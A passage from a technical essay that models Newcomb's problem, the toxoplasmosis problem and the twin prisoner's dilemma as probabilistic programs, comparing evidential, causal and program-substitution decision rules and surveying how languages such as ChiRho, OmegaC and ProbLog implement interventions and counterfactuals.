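One-boxing has probability 0.001 in each version. In the first, it is worth $8, because an agent that takes one box has a one-boxing disposition, which the predictor has probably detected. In the second, the agent has a two-boxing disposition whatever it ends up doing, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.2. One-boxing is then worth $2 and two-boxing $3. If the agent were certain of a one-boxing disposition and could take both boxes by accident, one-boxing would be worth $8 and two-boxing $9. An agent that knows its disposition and regards departures from it as accidents will therefore always find two-boxing a dollar better, even if it follows EDT. EDT gives its familiar recommendation to one-box only if the agent is uncertain of its disposition.

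A slip may also be evidence that something bad has happened. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that is almost certain to take a suboptimal action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the best action pays $10 and the other pays $6, but a hit does $5 worth of damage. Conditioning on the best action implies a hit, so the agent values that action at $5 and prefers the one that pays $6.

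The same difficulty affects agents that learn the consequences of their actions by occasionally choosing at random (epsilon-exploration). *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that such an agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action regularly. Its example is a job interview with an excellent judge of character. Stealing from the interviewer might pay off as a rare random act, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might not think a single anomaly worth punishing. An agent that stole regularly would do badly, because the interviewer would recognize it as untrustworthy. Telling the agent when it is exploring would not help, because it could then treat exploration as a separate case and not apply what it learned to its ordinary choices.

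## Computing the causal choice by intervention

A CDT agent values an action by overwriting the line that sets the choice and averaging the payoff over every run of the edited program. To value one-boxing in program (a), it runs

```
disposition = uniform(one, two)
prediction  = disposition if flip(0.8) else other(disposition)
choice      = one
payoff      = pay(prediction, choice)
```

The disposition still influences the prediction but no longer influences the choice. Half of all runs have a one-boxing disposition, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. The closed box is therefore full with probability 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. Writing `choice = two` instead leaves the first two lines alone, so this probability stays the same. The expected payoffs are

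- one box: 0.5 · $10 + 0.5 · $0 = $5
- both boxes: 0.5 · $11 + 0.5 · $1 = $6

and CDT takes both boxes. With the original stakes, Everitt and colleagues get the same pattern: $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

The action prior changes both causal values but not the one-dollar gap between them. It does not affect the evidential values in this program. If only 15% of agents take one box, the closed box is full with probability 0.15 · 0.8 + 0.85 · 0.2 = 0.29, and the causal values become $2.90 and $3.90.

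With equal priors, the values are still $5 and $6 even if the predictor is perfect. Half of the edited runs for one-boxing then pair a one-boxer with an empty box, which never happens in the original program. Defenders of one-boxing will object that the agent knows this combination never occurs. Causal decision theorists reply that its absence is due to how people with each disposition choose, and that nothing about the boxes would stop them from choosing otherwise.

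Because an intervention discards no runs, it never divides by the probability of the action, so an agent that is certain to take both boxes can still compute a value for one-boxing. The first line of its program is `disposition = two`, so the closed box is full with probability 0.2, and one-boxing is worth $2 and two-boxing $3. The agent that expected to take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it also gets a sensible answer, because overwriting the action doesn't make a hit any more likely. Intervention also needs fewer runs. If one-boxing has probability 0.001, the edited program needs about 1,600 runs to estimate its value with a standard error of 10 cents, whereas rejection sampling needed 1.6 million to estimate the evidential value.

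Program (c) also gives $5 and $6. The edit replaces only the agent's own call to its policy, so the predictor's call still runs the original policy. Replacing the policy in both places would give a different result.

### The toxoplasmosis problem in the same form

As a program, the toxoplasmosis problem takes three lines:

```
parasite = flip(0.5)
pet      = flip(0.8) if parasite else flip(0.2)
utility  = (1 if pet else 0) - (10 if parasite else 0)
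```

It gives these joint probabilities, with the utilities in brackets:

| | Healthy | Infected |
|---|---|---|
| Does not pet | 0.4 (0) | 0.1 (−10) |
| Pets | 0.1 (1) | 0.4 (−9) |

Keeping one row and rescaling it gives the earlier evidential values, −7 for petting and −2 for not petting. Overwriting the program's second line leaves the infection rate at one half, which gives causal values of −4 for petting and −5 for not petting.

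The table above is the small Newcomb table with 10 subtracted from each payoff, "healthy" in place of "the closed box is full", and "pets" in place of "takes both boxes". The causal structure can also match. Everitt and colleagues formalize Newcomb's problem by first drawing the contents of the box with equal probabilities and then letting the action depend on the contents, as petting depends on the parasite.

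They also regard one-boxing and petting as the winning moves in the two problems. But a rule that uses only these two models cannot recommend both, because the models differ only in their labels and a constant. Anyone who wants both answers has to model some difference between a predictor and a parasite. Program (c) does this by making the predictor run the agent's code, which no parasite does.

### When an OBSERVE line carries the correlation

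Program (b) has no disposition. It draws the prediction and the choice independently and relies on an OBSERVE line to make them match. Di Lavore and colleagues do not define interventions for their language, so the results below are calculations from the definitions of OBSERVE and do. Overwriting the choice in (b) gives

```
prediction = uniform(one, two)
choice     = one
correct    = flip(0.8) if prediction == choice else flip(0.2)
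OBSERVE correct = true
payoff     = pay(prediction, choice)
```

The probability that the prediction is one-boxing and the run passes the OBSERVE line is now 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4. For a two-boxing prediction, it is 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing by their total gives 0.8 and 0.2, so taking one box has an expected value of $8. With `choice = two`, the probabilities are reversed and taking both boxes has an expected value of $3, so the causal method gives the same answer as the evidential method, which is to take one box.

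This happens because the choice line in (b) does not use any other variable. Overwriting it removes only a factor of 0.5, which rescaling would have cancelled anyway. By a rule of Pearl's do-calculus, explained in *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* (2022), intervening on a variable and conditioning on it give the same result if the other observed facts block every back-door path, meaning every path that begins with an arrow into that variable. In (b), no arrow points into the choice, so there are no back-door paths to block.

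The edited program can also mislead someone who is looking for causes. According to Probabilistic Models of Cognition, B causally depends on A if editing the program to set A to different values changes the distribution of B. In the edited (b), the prediction is one-boxing with probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the choice, so by this test the prediction causally depends on the choice. But the line that draws the prediction doesn't use the choice. The textbook applies the test to programs without conditions, and separately warns that conditioning on a common effect correlates our beliefs about two causes without making either depend on the other.

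In a set of 1,000 imagined games, a coin decides whether the closed box is full, and 500 boxes are full. Everyone takes one box, and the organizer then removes games from the record, mostly ones with wrong predictions. About 400 games with a full box remain and 100 with an empty one, so the players in those games won $8 on average. If everyone takes both boxes instead, 100 games with a full box remain and 400 with an empty one, for an average of $3. The choice has no effect on how many boxes are full, only on which games stay on the record.

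### Observing before editing

The alternative is to apply the OBSERVE line to the unedited run and change the choice afterwards. This takes a second variable for the new choice:

```
prediction = uniform(one, two)
choice     = uniform(one, two)
correct    = flip(0.8) if prediction == choice else flip(0.2)
OBSERVE correct = true
new_choice = one
payoff     = pay(prediction, new_choice)
```

The OBSERVE line now constrains only the original choice. It leaves 500 of the 1,000 games, and the closed box is full in 250 of those 500. Giving every remaining player one box yields $5 on average, and giving them both boxes yields $6, as in program (a). *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes software that automates this separation by applying the evidence to one copy of a program and the intervention to another.

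Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, show how much the order can matter with three equations:

$$T=E_T,\qquad X=\alpha T+E_X,\qquad Y=X+\beta T+E_Y$$

The $E$ terms are independent random inputs. $T$ influences $Y$ directly and also through $X$. If we set $T$ first and observe $X=x$ afterward, then $X$ has the same value for every setting of $T$, so raising $T$ from 0 to 1 raises the average of $Y$ by only $\beta$. If we observe $X=x$ first and then set $T$, we learn only about the random inputs from the observation. $X$ still changes with $T$, so raising $T$ from 0 to 1 raises the average of $Y$ by $\alpha+\beta$.

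They also prove that the order makes no difference if the edited variable is not an ancestor of the observed one, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. This covers the transparent-box version under program (a), where the agent observes a prediction that its choice does not influence. But in (b), the choice is an ancestor of `correct`, so the order matters.

In the usual notation, $P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x),z)$, the conditioning on $z$ takes place after the intervention, as *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* notes. Chen and colleagues use the same order for a model with a built-in selection step, which they describe as rejection sampling and leave in place when they intervene. A user who writes (b) and applies the standard definition will therefore get $8 and $3.

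If we observe first, we are asking the counterfactual question of what the players in the games that stayed on the record would have won if they had chosen differently. *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables* (Pearl, 2015) contrasts this counterfactual conditioning with the conditioning of the do-calculus. Chen and colleagues compare counterfactual conditioning to going back in time to treat people whom we selected by their later results. To avoid mixing up the two questions, they advise against intervening on any ancestor of a selection variable once the selection is part of the model, which rules out intervening on the choice in (b).

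For CDT, however, the counterfactual question is the relevant one. Gibbard and Harper defined the causal rule using the probabilities of statements about what would happen if the agent took a given action. An agent in Newcomb's problem already knows that predictions tend to be right. Under CDT, it uses that knowledge to estimate how likely the box is to be full, but the prediction need not stay right when the agent considers the other action.

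### Which constraints should survive an intervention

Some constraints should hold under every intervention. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) describes a model that contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Outside factors set the Celsius value to 35, a constraint ties the two scales together, and a patient suffers heatstroke at 40°C or more. Setting the Celsius value to 40 causes heatstroke, but setting the Fahrenheit value to 104, the same temperature, leaves the model without a solution because the Celsius equation still gives 35. The paper therefore adds an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. Once Celsius is disconnected, the constraint sets it to 40 when Fahrenheit is set to 104, and the patient suffers heatstroke.

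With a perfect predictor, the same problem occurs in half of program (b)'s runs. If the prediction line has drawn two-boxing and the edit sets the choice to one-boxing, the prediction and the choice cannot match. The program discards those runs and rescales the others, so the modeller sees a value of $10 for one-boxing and no sign of a conflict.

The two temperature readings have to agree because they describe the same fact. A prediction and a later choice are separate events, and a causal decision theorist thinks the agent could make them differ. A modeller who expresses a correlation as a constraint therefore has to decide whether it would still hold if someone intervened to set one of the variables. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) includes this decision in the model by specifying the interventions under which each constraint applies. If the match in (b) does not apply once someone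 sets the choice, the edit should also delete the OBSERVE line.

Deleting the line and observing first give the same values when half of all agents take one box, but not otherwise. The table shows the value of one box and then of both, with a uniform prediction line throughout:

| Treatment of program (b) | Choice line draws one-boxing 50% of the time | Choice line draws one-boxing 15% of the time |
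|---|---|---|
| Edit the choice, keep OBSERVE in force | $8, $3 | $8, $3 |
| Apply OBSERVE, then edit the choice | $5, $6 | $2.90, $3.90 |
| Edit the choice and delete OBSERVE | $5, $6 | $5, $6 |

The middle row agrees with program (a) in both columns. Deleting the line also leads to two-boxing, but it throws away information. If most people take both boxes and the predictor is usually right, most closed boxes are empty, and an agent should know this before it chooses.

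### The same probabilities with different causes

A correlation can also mislead in a program that has no OBSERVE line. Suppose the supposed predictor secretly watches the agent choose, sees the choice correctly 80% of the time, and only then fills the box:

```
choice     = uniform(one, two)
prediction = choice if flip(0.8) else other(choice)
payoff     = pay(prediction, choice)
```

The joint probabilities are again 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. EDT still values the actions at $8 and $3, but now overwriting the choice gives $8 and $3 too, because the choice causes the contents of the box. CDT therefore takes one box here. The argument for taking both boxes doesn't apply, since it assumed that the contents were already fixed.

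The same reversal works in the toxoplasmosis program. If the program draws `pet` first, with probability 0.5, and then draws the parasite with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 otherwise, every entry in the table stays the same. But the causal values change from −4 and −5 to −7 and −2, as if petting spread the infection. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can do something similar to any problem by treating uncertainty about the hidden state as chance in the environment's response. This leaves EDT's advice and the probabilities of actions and percepts unchanged, but makes CDT's advice agree with EDT's.

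A program has a causal reading whether or not its writer intended one. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines interventions directly on programs, first for deterministic programs and then for probabilistic ones. Someone who orders a program's lines to make sampling convenient will therefore still get an answer for every intervention, but the answer may be wrong. This mistake does not affect EDT's advice, and no record of ordinary games can reveal it.

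An experiment could help. Suppose a coin made each player's choice after the predictor had finished. Under program (a), the closed box would be full equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers. If the predictor was secretly watching, it would be full four times as often for one-boxers. The experiment would not settle whether an agent's deliberate choice is enough like a coin toss to count as an intervention. Everitt and colleagues leave it to the modeller to decide what to put in the hidden state and what to treat as chance, and they know of no general principle for deciding.

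## How programming languages carry out interventions and counterfactuals

A person can make each of the edits described so far by hand, by finding the line that sets the choice, replacing it and running the program again. This becomes laborious when a modeller wants to compare many edits or change a step deep inside a simulation, so several programming languages automate it. They differ in which steps a user can edit and in whether the edited run uses the same random draws as the original.

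### Intervention as a function on programs

*Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, a tutorial for the ChiRho library from the research organisation Basis, treats an intervention as a function that takes a program and returns another program. A program then describes a family of distributions, one for each intervention, and running it unedited gives only one of them.

Its example is a population in which stress makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Smokers have a 71% risk of cancer and non-smokers 24%. Overwriting the smoking step gives a risk of 50% if everyone is made to smoke and 45% if no one is, so stress accounts for 42 of the 47 percentage points between smokers and non-smokers.

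An intervention can replace a step in a program with something other than a constant. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel et al., 2021) lists interventions that make a variable depend on different things, increase its old value by 20%, or fail with some probability and leave the old value in place. An agent whose hand sometimes slips could use the last kind of intervention to evaluate an attempt to take one box.

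A user of CDT may also be unsure which program is right. *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (Witty, Lew and colleagues, 2019) writes a prior over causal models as another probabilistic program and updates it on both observations and interventions. In the small Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the supposed predictor secretly watches the agent choose. Records of ordinary games cannot change q. Averaged over the two programs, the causal value of one-boxing is 5 + 3q dollars and that of two-boxing is 6 − 3q dollars, so CDT takes one box if q is above 1/6.

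### Ways of making the edit

To intervene, users of Church, the language of the textbook Probabilistic Models of Cognition, rewrite the source code themselves. Basis also starts with a change to the source code, but keeps the line that draws `smokes` and adds `smokes = value` below it. The program still draws the natural value, but later lines use only the imposed one, so the result is the same as overwriting the line.

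Pyro, a probabilistic language built on Python, names each random step and lets other code intercept that step as it runs. In ChiRho, which extends Pyro, a user writes `do(causal_model, {"smokes": value})` and gets back a new model in which the steps after "smokes" receive the imposed value. The source code doesn't change, and the same edit works on any model with a step of that name. Pyro doesn't name ordinary assignments, which draw nothing at random, so a user who wanted to intervene on `choice = disposition` in program (a) would first have to register it as a random step with only one possible value.

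ProbLog programs consist of random facts, each true with a stated probability, and logical rules such as "the road is wet if it rains" and "the road is wet if the sprinkler is on". Because several rules may lead to the same conclusion, Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, intervene on a statement by deleting every rule that concludes it. To make the statement true, they then add it as a fact. To make it false, they add nothing, because ProbLog treats whatever it cannot derive as false.

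OmegaC, the language that Tavares and colleagues designed, can edit any named variable, random or not. Consider two lines:

```
x = 0
y = x + 1
```

In most languages, y is just the number 1 after the second line, so changing x afterwards doesn't affect it. OmegaC uses lazy evaluation, which means it stores the expression `x + 1` with the definitions it relies on and computes y only when the program uses it. To find what y would have been if x had been −1, OmegaC copies these definitions, sets x to −1 throughout the copy and computes y from it. This gives 0, while the original y is still 1, and a program can use both values in the same expression.

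Tavares and colleagues also prove that `do` cannot be defined as shorthand for features the language already had. Their proof compares two functions that each take a function f and return a new function that outputs f(0). The first recomputes f(0) on every call to the new function, while the second computes it once, in advance, and stores the result. Without `do`, replacing one with the other never changes a program's behavior. But suppose that f returns the variable p, which is 0 when the program builds the new function, and that a user intervenes to set p to 1 during the call. The first version then returns 1 and the second returns 0. Storing a result to save time can therefore change the effect of an intervention, even though it doesn't change the output of ordinary runs.

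*Dynamic Scope Laziness Counterfactuals*, the abstract of a 2021 ICFP talk about OmegaC, traces the operator to two older ideas, lazy evaluation and dynamic scope. Under dynamic scope, a function's variables are looked up where the function is called rather than where it was written. Both ideas make programs harder to follow, and Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, treat them as drawbacks that come with OmegaC's flexibility. They also criticize ChiRho for tying its causal operations to Pyro's system for intercepting steps and to the array operations of PyTorch, the numerical library Pyro is built on.

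### Counterfactual queries

A counterfactual query asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. Pearl's procedure for answering it has three steps:

1. Infer the program's random inputs from the observations.
2. Edit the program.
3. Rerun the edited program with the inputs from step 1.

Tavares and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. A player picks a number, the game draws a whole number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two are at most 1 apart. Suppose a player picks 1 and loses. The draw must have been 3, 4, 5 or 6. If we change the pick to 4 and keep the draw, the player wins in three of these four cases, so the probability that 4 would have won is 3/4. With a fresh draw, picking 4 would win with probability 3/7.

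The three steps require storing what the observations imply about every random input. An alternative is to write the program twice, with both copies reading the same inputs, and then observe one copy and edit the other. Kiesel and colleagues automate this in ProbLog, adapting the "twin network" that Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced for causal models. Their example is a road beside a field with a sprinkler. Here it is in the notation of the earlier programs, without a separate variable for the wet pavement:

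```
u1 = flip(0.5)
u2 = flip(0.7)
u3 = flip(0.1)
u4 = flip(0.6)

warm      = u1
sprinkler = warm and u2
rain      = u3 if warm else u4
slippery  = rain or sprinkler
```

The variable `warm` stands for spring or summer, the only seasons when the sprinkler runs. Rain has probability 0.1 in those seasons and 0.6 in the others. Somebody observes that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery, and asks whether the road would be slippery if the sprinkler were off.

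Editing the program and then adding the observation fails, because the sprinkler is never on in the edited program and no run survives. The solution is to leave the lines above alone and add a second copy:

```
new_warm      = u1
new_sprinkler = false
new_rain      = u3 if new_warm else u4
new_slippery  = new_rain or new_sprinkler

OBSERVE sprinkler = true
OBSERVE slippery = true
```

Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 fall in the warm seasons, and the sprinkler is on in 3,500 of those. The road is slippery in all 3,500, so the OBSERVE lines keep exactly these runs. In the edited copy, only rain can make the road slippery, and it rains in 350 of the 3,500 runs, so the answer is 10%.

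If we switch the sprinkler off without having observed anything, the season is still uncertain and the road is slippery with probability 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 35%. If we instead observe that the sprinkler is off, a cold season becomes more likely and the probability rises to about 48%. The counterfactual probability is lower than both because we first observe the sprinkler running, and it runs only in a warm season.

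The earlier version of program (b), which observed first and then set `new_choice`, was a small duplicated program. It copied only the choice and the payoff, because the prediction did not depend on the choice.

Kiesel and colleagues prove that their method gives the same answers as Pearl's three steps if the program has exactly one solution for every setting of the random facts under every intervention. A program in which no statement depends on itself, directly or through other statements, always meets this condition. The method still returns numbers for some programs that don't meet the condition, but Kiesel and colleagues say it is unclear what those numbers mean.

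ChiRho avoids writing out the second copy. Wang and colleagues reproduce its core in Haskell, where a value has separate versions for the actual and edited worlds if it differs between them, and is shared otherwise. In their example, a car starts if it has fuel (probability 0.8) and a working battery (0.9). Given that it failed to start this morning, the query is whether it would have started if somebody had refuelled it the night before. The fuel has two versions and the battery has one. The car would have started if the battery was working and only the fuel was missing, which has probability 0.9 · 0.2 / (1 − 0.9 · 0.8) = 9/14, or about 64%.

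#### Which inputs stay the same

The answer to a counterfactual question depends on how the modeller divides the program's randomness into inputs. The sprinkler program uses u3 for rain in the warm seasons and u4 for rain in the cold ones. Suppose it rained on a spring day. The probability that it would have rained if the season had been autumn is 60%, because the spring rain gives information about u3 but none about u4.

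Now suppose the program draws a single number between 0 and 1, and it rains if the number is below 0.1 in a warm season or below 0.6 in a cold one. Every observation and every outcome of an intervention has the same probability as before. But a number low enough for rain in spring is also low enough for rain in autumn, so the answer becomes 100%. No experiment can show which version is right, because nobody can observe the same day in both seasons.

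This ambiguity usually doesn't affect CDT. An agent normally chooses before it observes any effects of its action, and in that case only the probabilities under intervention matter.

#### Counterfactuals by sampling

Programs with many random inputs need approximation. *MultiVerse* (Perov, Graham and colleagues, 2019) uses importance sampling, which draws many settings of the inputs and weights each by how well it fits the observations. The system then makes the edit in each sample, recomputes whatever depends on the edit, and averages the results using the original weights.

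If the random inputs fully determine an observed value, most sampled inputs contradict the observation and are useless. MultiVerse therefore makes the noise in an observed step an explicit input and solves for the noise value that would produce the observation.

Perov and colleagues believed that Pyro users would generally draw one set of samples to represent the observations and then sample again from that set, which adds error. They compared Pyro with MultiVerse on 1,000 randomly generated models, small enough to compute the exact answers. MultiVerse produced 5,000 samples about 14 times as fast as Pyro. An optimised version of MultiVerse had an average error of 0.0054, against 0.0072 for Pyro. The comparison used a 2019 version of Pyro, and Perov and colleagues note that a user could avoid the second round of sampling by reusing Pyro's records of its runs.

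With sampling, researchers can ask counterfactual questions about detailed simulations. Tavares and colleagues imagine an expert witness who has one frame of video from a crash in which a speeding car hit a pedestrian. Their program simulates the car, the pedestrian and an obstacle that blocks the driver's view, and renders the scene as an image. They condition the program on the video frame and the crash, reduce the car's speed to the limit and rerun it, and find that the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian.

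### Single-world intervention programs

Duplication roughly doubles the length of a program, even if the edit affects only one step. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (March 2026) replaces the second copy with a local rewrite. The rewrite deletes the rules that derive the edited statement and substitutes a new constant for that statement wherever other rules use it. In the sprinkler program, it removes the line that sets `sprinkler` and changes the last line to `slippery = rain or sprinkler_fixed`, where `sprinkler_fixed` is false.

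The idea comes from single-world intervention graphs, which split a variable into the value it would take naturally and the value somebody imposes. A person's natural decision can then appear in the same model as the treatment a doctor assigns.

Kiesel and colleagues had tested their method on random graphs in which a traveller picks a path and may get trapped on the way. On graphs of the same kind, the single-world programs took about 35% less time on average than the duplicated ones. The rewrite saves nothing in the worst case, where every rule uses the edited statement.

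The paper also presents a proof that the new programs give the right counterfactual probabilities, assuming that the original program encodes the causal model faithfully and has exactly one solution for each setting of its random facts. The proof checks observations in an unedited copy of the program, as Kiesel and colleagues do, but the published algorithm checks them in the rewritten program.

In the sprinkler example, the rewritten program has no rule that could turn the sprinkler on, so the observation that it was on has probability zero, which is the problem that duplication solved. If we observe only that the road is slippery, the algorithm calculates the probability of a slippery road given a slippery road, which is 1. In the duplicated program, the road is slippery in 6,650 of 10,000 runs, and in 3,500 of those 6,650 it stays slippery with the sprinkler off, so the correct answer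 is about 53%.

Chen and colleagues' result on the order of observing and editing implies that the two methods agree if the edit cannot affect anything observed, so the faster one is suitable for most uses of CDT. For other queries, the methods can give different answers, so the 35% saving is not a like-for-like comparison.

The paper objects to duplication because it relies on assumptions about how the actual and edited worlds relate, and no experiment can check those assumptions. The example of rain in spring and autumn shows that the problem is real. But anyone who asks the question in that example needs such an assumption whatever software they use, because the probabilities of observations and interventions do not determine the answer.

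### Steps that run sometimes or many times

Tavares and colleagues point out that a causal graph corresponds to a program with no branches or loops, in which every step runs exactly once. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) defines interventions and counterfactuals for this case as changes to a diagram of boxes and wires. In a general program, different steps can run each time, and an edit can change which steps run.

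#### Branches

Probabilistic Models of Cognition defines A as depending on B if evaluating A ever requires the program to evaluate B. Because programs can branch, a single run may use only some of these dependencies.

An action inside a branch can make the values from EDT and CDT differ even when nothing influences both the action and the payoff. In this program, a person gets to choose only if they receive an invitation:

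```
invited = flip(0.5)
if invited:
    choice = uniform(one, two)
    payoff = 5 if choice == one else 6
else:
    payoff = 0
```

`OBSERVE choice = one` keeps only runs in which the person made a choice, so EDT values the first option at $5 and the second at $6. Overwriting the choice line has no effect on the half of runs that never reach it, so CDT values the options at $2.50 and $3. Both rules prefer the second option, but EDT averages over people who make a choice, while CDT averages over everyone. Adding `OBSERVE invited = true` makes the values equal and is also the natural way to model an agent that knows it is choosing.

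An edit can also cause a step to run for the first time. Suppose we know that somebody received no invitation and ask what they would have earned with one. Their `choice` step never ran, so we learn nothing about its random draw from the observation, and the rerun has to use the original probabilities. OmegaC handles this by treating all of a program's random inputs as one list that exists before the run begins. The edited program can then read an input that the original run never used.

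#### Loops and recursion

Overwriting a line inside a loop changes every pass. If that line chooses an agent's action, the edit changes all the agent's actions, although the modeller may want to change only the next one.

Tavares and colleagues simulated a diabetic patient's blood glucose with a recursive function that updated the patient's state in small time steps. They wanted to know whether a meal at a particular time would have prevented a dangerous drop, but the state was a local variable inside the function, so an intervention from outside could not reach it. They added a function to each step that normally returned the state unchanged. They then intervened by replacing this function with one that added food at the chosen time and did nothing at any other time.

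The forum post *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* uses interventions to implement recursion. To compute the factorial of 4, its model calls a copy of itself with n set to 3, that copy calls another with n set to 2, and so on. Because evaluation is lazy, the recursion stops at the copy where n is 0, which doesn't need a result from another copy. Each copy draws its own random values. This works for predicting the effect of an intervention, but for a counterfactual the edited copy must keep the original draws.

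Recursion can also produce a model with no limit on the number of variables. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) extends interventions to infinitely many variables, including in simulations whose causal structure is only implicit in the code. It also gives axioms for reasoning about what would happen under such interventions.

#### The identity of a step after an edit

Rerunning an edited program with the same inputs requires a rule for matching those inputs to the program's steps. Suppose a program reads its inputs in order, using the first five for a gambler's coin tosses and the sixth for the weather. If we edit the program so that the gambler tosses only four coins, the fifth input now determines the weather. The weather may therefore change, even though the coin tosses don't affect it in the story.

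OmegaC identifies each input by the place in the code that reads it and the number of times the program has already passed that place. The weather therefore keeps the same input however many coins the gambler tosses.

This rule doesn't settle every case. If the edit makes the gambler skip the second toss, the original third toss happens on the second pass through the loop and gets the skipped toss's input. That is reasonable if the inputs belong to positions in the sequence, but not if each belongs to a particular coin. The modeller has to decide which is right and label the inputs accordingly.

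Some values have no name that a user could refer to. Tavares and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that OmegaC cannot intervene on the sum inside the brackets in `2 * (x + 2)` until somebody rewrites the program to name it. Wang and colleagues have the modeller mark each place where interventions are allowed, and these places appear in the program's type. A decision problem needs such a mark at the agent's action. If the action comes from a named function that a predictor also calls, as in program (c), the modeller could mark the function instead, and an intervention would then change the predictor's call too.

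## Replacing the agent's program everywhere it runs

If a predictor calls the same function that the agent uses to choose, editing that function changes both the prediction and the choice. This happens in program (c) of the small Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's policy and gets the result wrong 20% of the time. An agent deciding whether to take one box can therefore edit the program in two ways.

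### Two edits to the same program

The first edit overrides the result of the agent's own call and leaves the predictor's call alone:

```
policy     = uniform(always_one, always_two)
simulated  = policy()
prediction = simulated if flip(0.8) else other(simulated)
choice     = one
payoff     = pay(prediction, choice)
```

The second edit replaces the definition of the policy, so both calls run the new code:

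```
policy     = always_one
simulated  = policy()
prediction = simulated if flip(0.8) else other(simulated)
choice     = policy()
payoff     = pay(prediction, choice)
```

In the first program, the closed box is full with probability 0.5, whatever the agent does. In the second, it is full with probability 0.2 if the new policy is `always_two` and 0.8 otherwise.

| Edit | Take one box | Take both |
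|---|---|---|
| Override the agent's own call | $5 | $6 |
| Replace the policy's definition | $8 | $3 |

The second edit is program substitution: replacing the agent's code everywhere the world program uses it. It gives the same values as EDT here because nothing in the program influences the policy line. In the toxoplasmosis problem, something does:

```
parasite = flip(0.5)
policy   = always_pet if flip(0.8 if parasite else 0.2) else never_pet
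pet      = policy()
```

Replacing the policy leaves the infection rate at one half, so it favours petting the kitten, as CDT does. Conditioning on the policy instead favours abstaining. An agent that uses program substitution therefore takes one box and pets the kitten, which Everitt and colleagues regard as the winning moves.

The idea of choosing this way goes back at least to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which an agent with source code S treats the world as a program that calls S. If S returns a different output, every part of the world that calls S with the same input receives that output. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should similarly choose the output it would like all instances of its decision function to give.

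### Why causal decision theorists override only one call

Standard CDT uses the first edit, because the predictor's call has finished by the time the agent chooses. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the objection to the second edit with a case of blackmail. A victim can avoid ruin by paying $1. FDT advises against paying, because blackmailers usually leave people alone if they expect them to refuse. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed, so escaping blackmail is not one of the options. Similarly, a causal decision theorist will say that an agent standing in front of the boxes cannot choose what the predictor's call returned.

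Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT imagines an impossible agent, one whose action differs from the output of its own decision function. The first program does contain such runs, since half of them combine `always_two` with taking one box. But Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists have to imagine this. When they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they can suppose that its decision function outputs one-boxing. A program can express this by redefining the policy after the predictor has run it:

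```
policy     = uniform(always_one, always_two)
simulated  = policy()
prediction = simulated if flip(0.8) else other(simulated)
policy     = always_one
choice     = policy()
payoff     = pay(prediction, choice)
```

The agent now acts on its current policy in every run, and the values are still $5 and $6. The two sides therefore disagree about how far back the edit should apply, and a causal decision theorist need not claim that agents can act against their own code.

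In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill suggests a "Global CDT", which evaluates acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. An engineer who could rewrite the agent before the predictor's call would compare $8 with $3 and install `always_one` for purely causal reasons.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. In the twin version, both run the same code. Suppose the agent's utilities are

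| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 10 | −20 |
| Agent defects | 20 | −5 |

The program calls one policy twice:

```
policy    = uniform(always_cooperate, always_defect)
own_move  = policy()
twin_move = policy()
utility   = pay(own_move, twin_move)
```

Overriding `own_move` leaves the twin cooperating half the time. Cooperation is then worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · (−20) = −5, and defection is worth 0.5 · 20 + 0.5 · (−5) = 7.5. Defection would be better whatever the twin's probability of cooperating. Replacing the policy changes both moves, so cooperation is worth 10 and defection −5.

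According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theory holds that when twins run the same algorithm, one twin's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate but does not cause the other to do so. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) reply that an agent controls its algorithm's output, and therefore also what the twin's copy of that algorithm does.

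Cooperation can be the better choice even if the twins don't match perfectly. If the twin's move agrees with the policy's output with probability r, replacing the policy makes cooperation worth 30r − 20 and defection 20 − 25r, so cooperation is better when r is above 8/11, or about 73%. With other stakes, a much weaker link can be enough. In a version by Neal, two embezzlers have each authorized a payment of $1 million to the other, and each can change hers to a payment of $1,000 to herself. EDT favours cooperating if one woman's cooperation makes the other's more likely by just over a tenth of a percentage point, but Neal recommends defecting.

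### Does the environment determine the right edit?

Program substitution can be stated without a do-operator. Write the environment as a function that takes a policy and returns its expected utility, then search for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi \mathrm{Env}(\pi).$$

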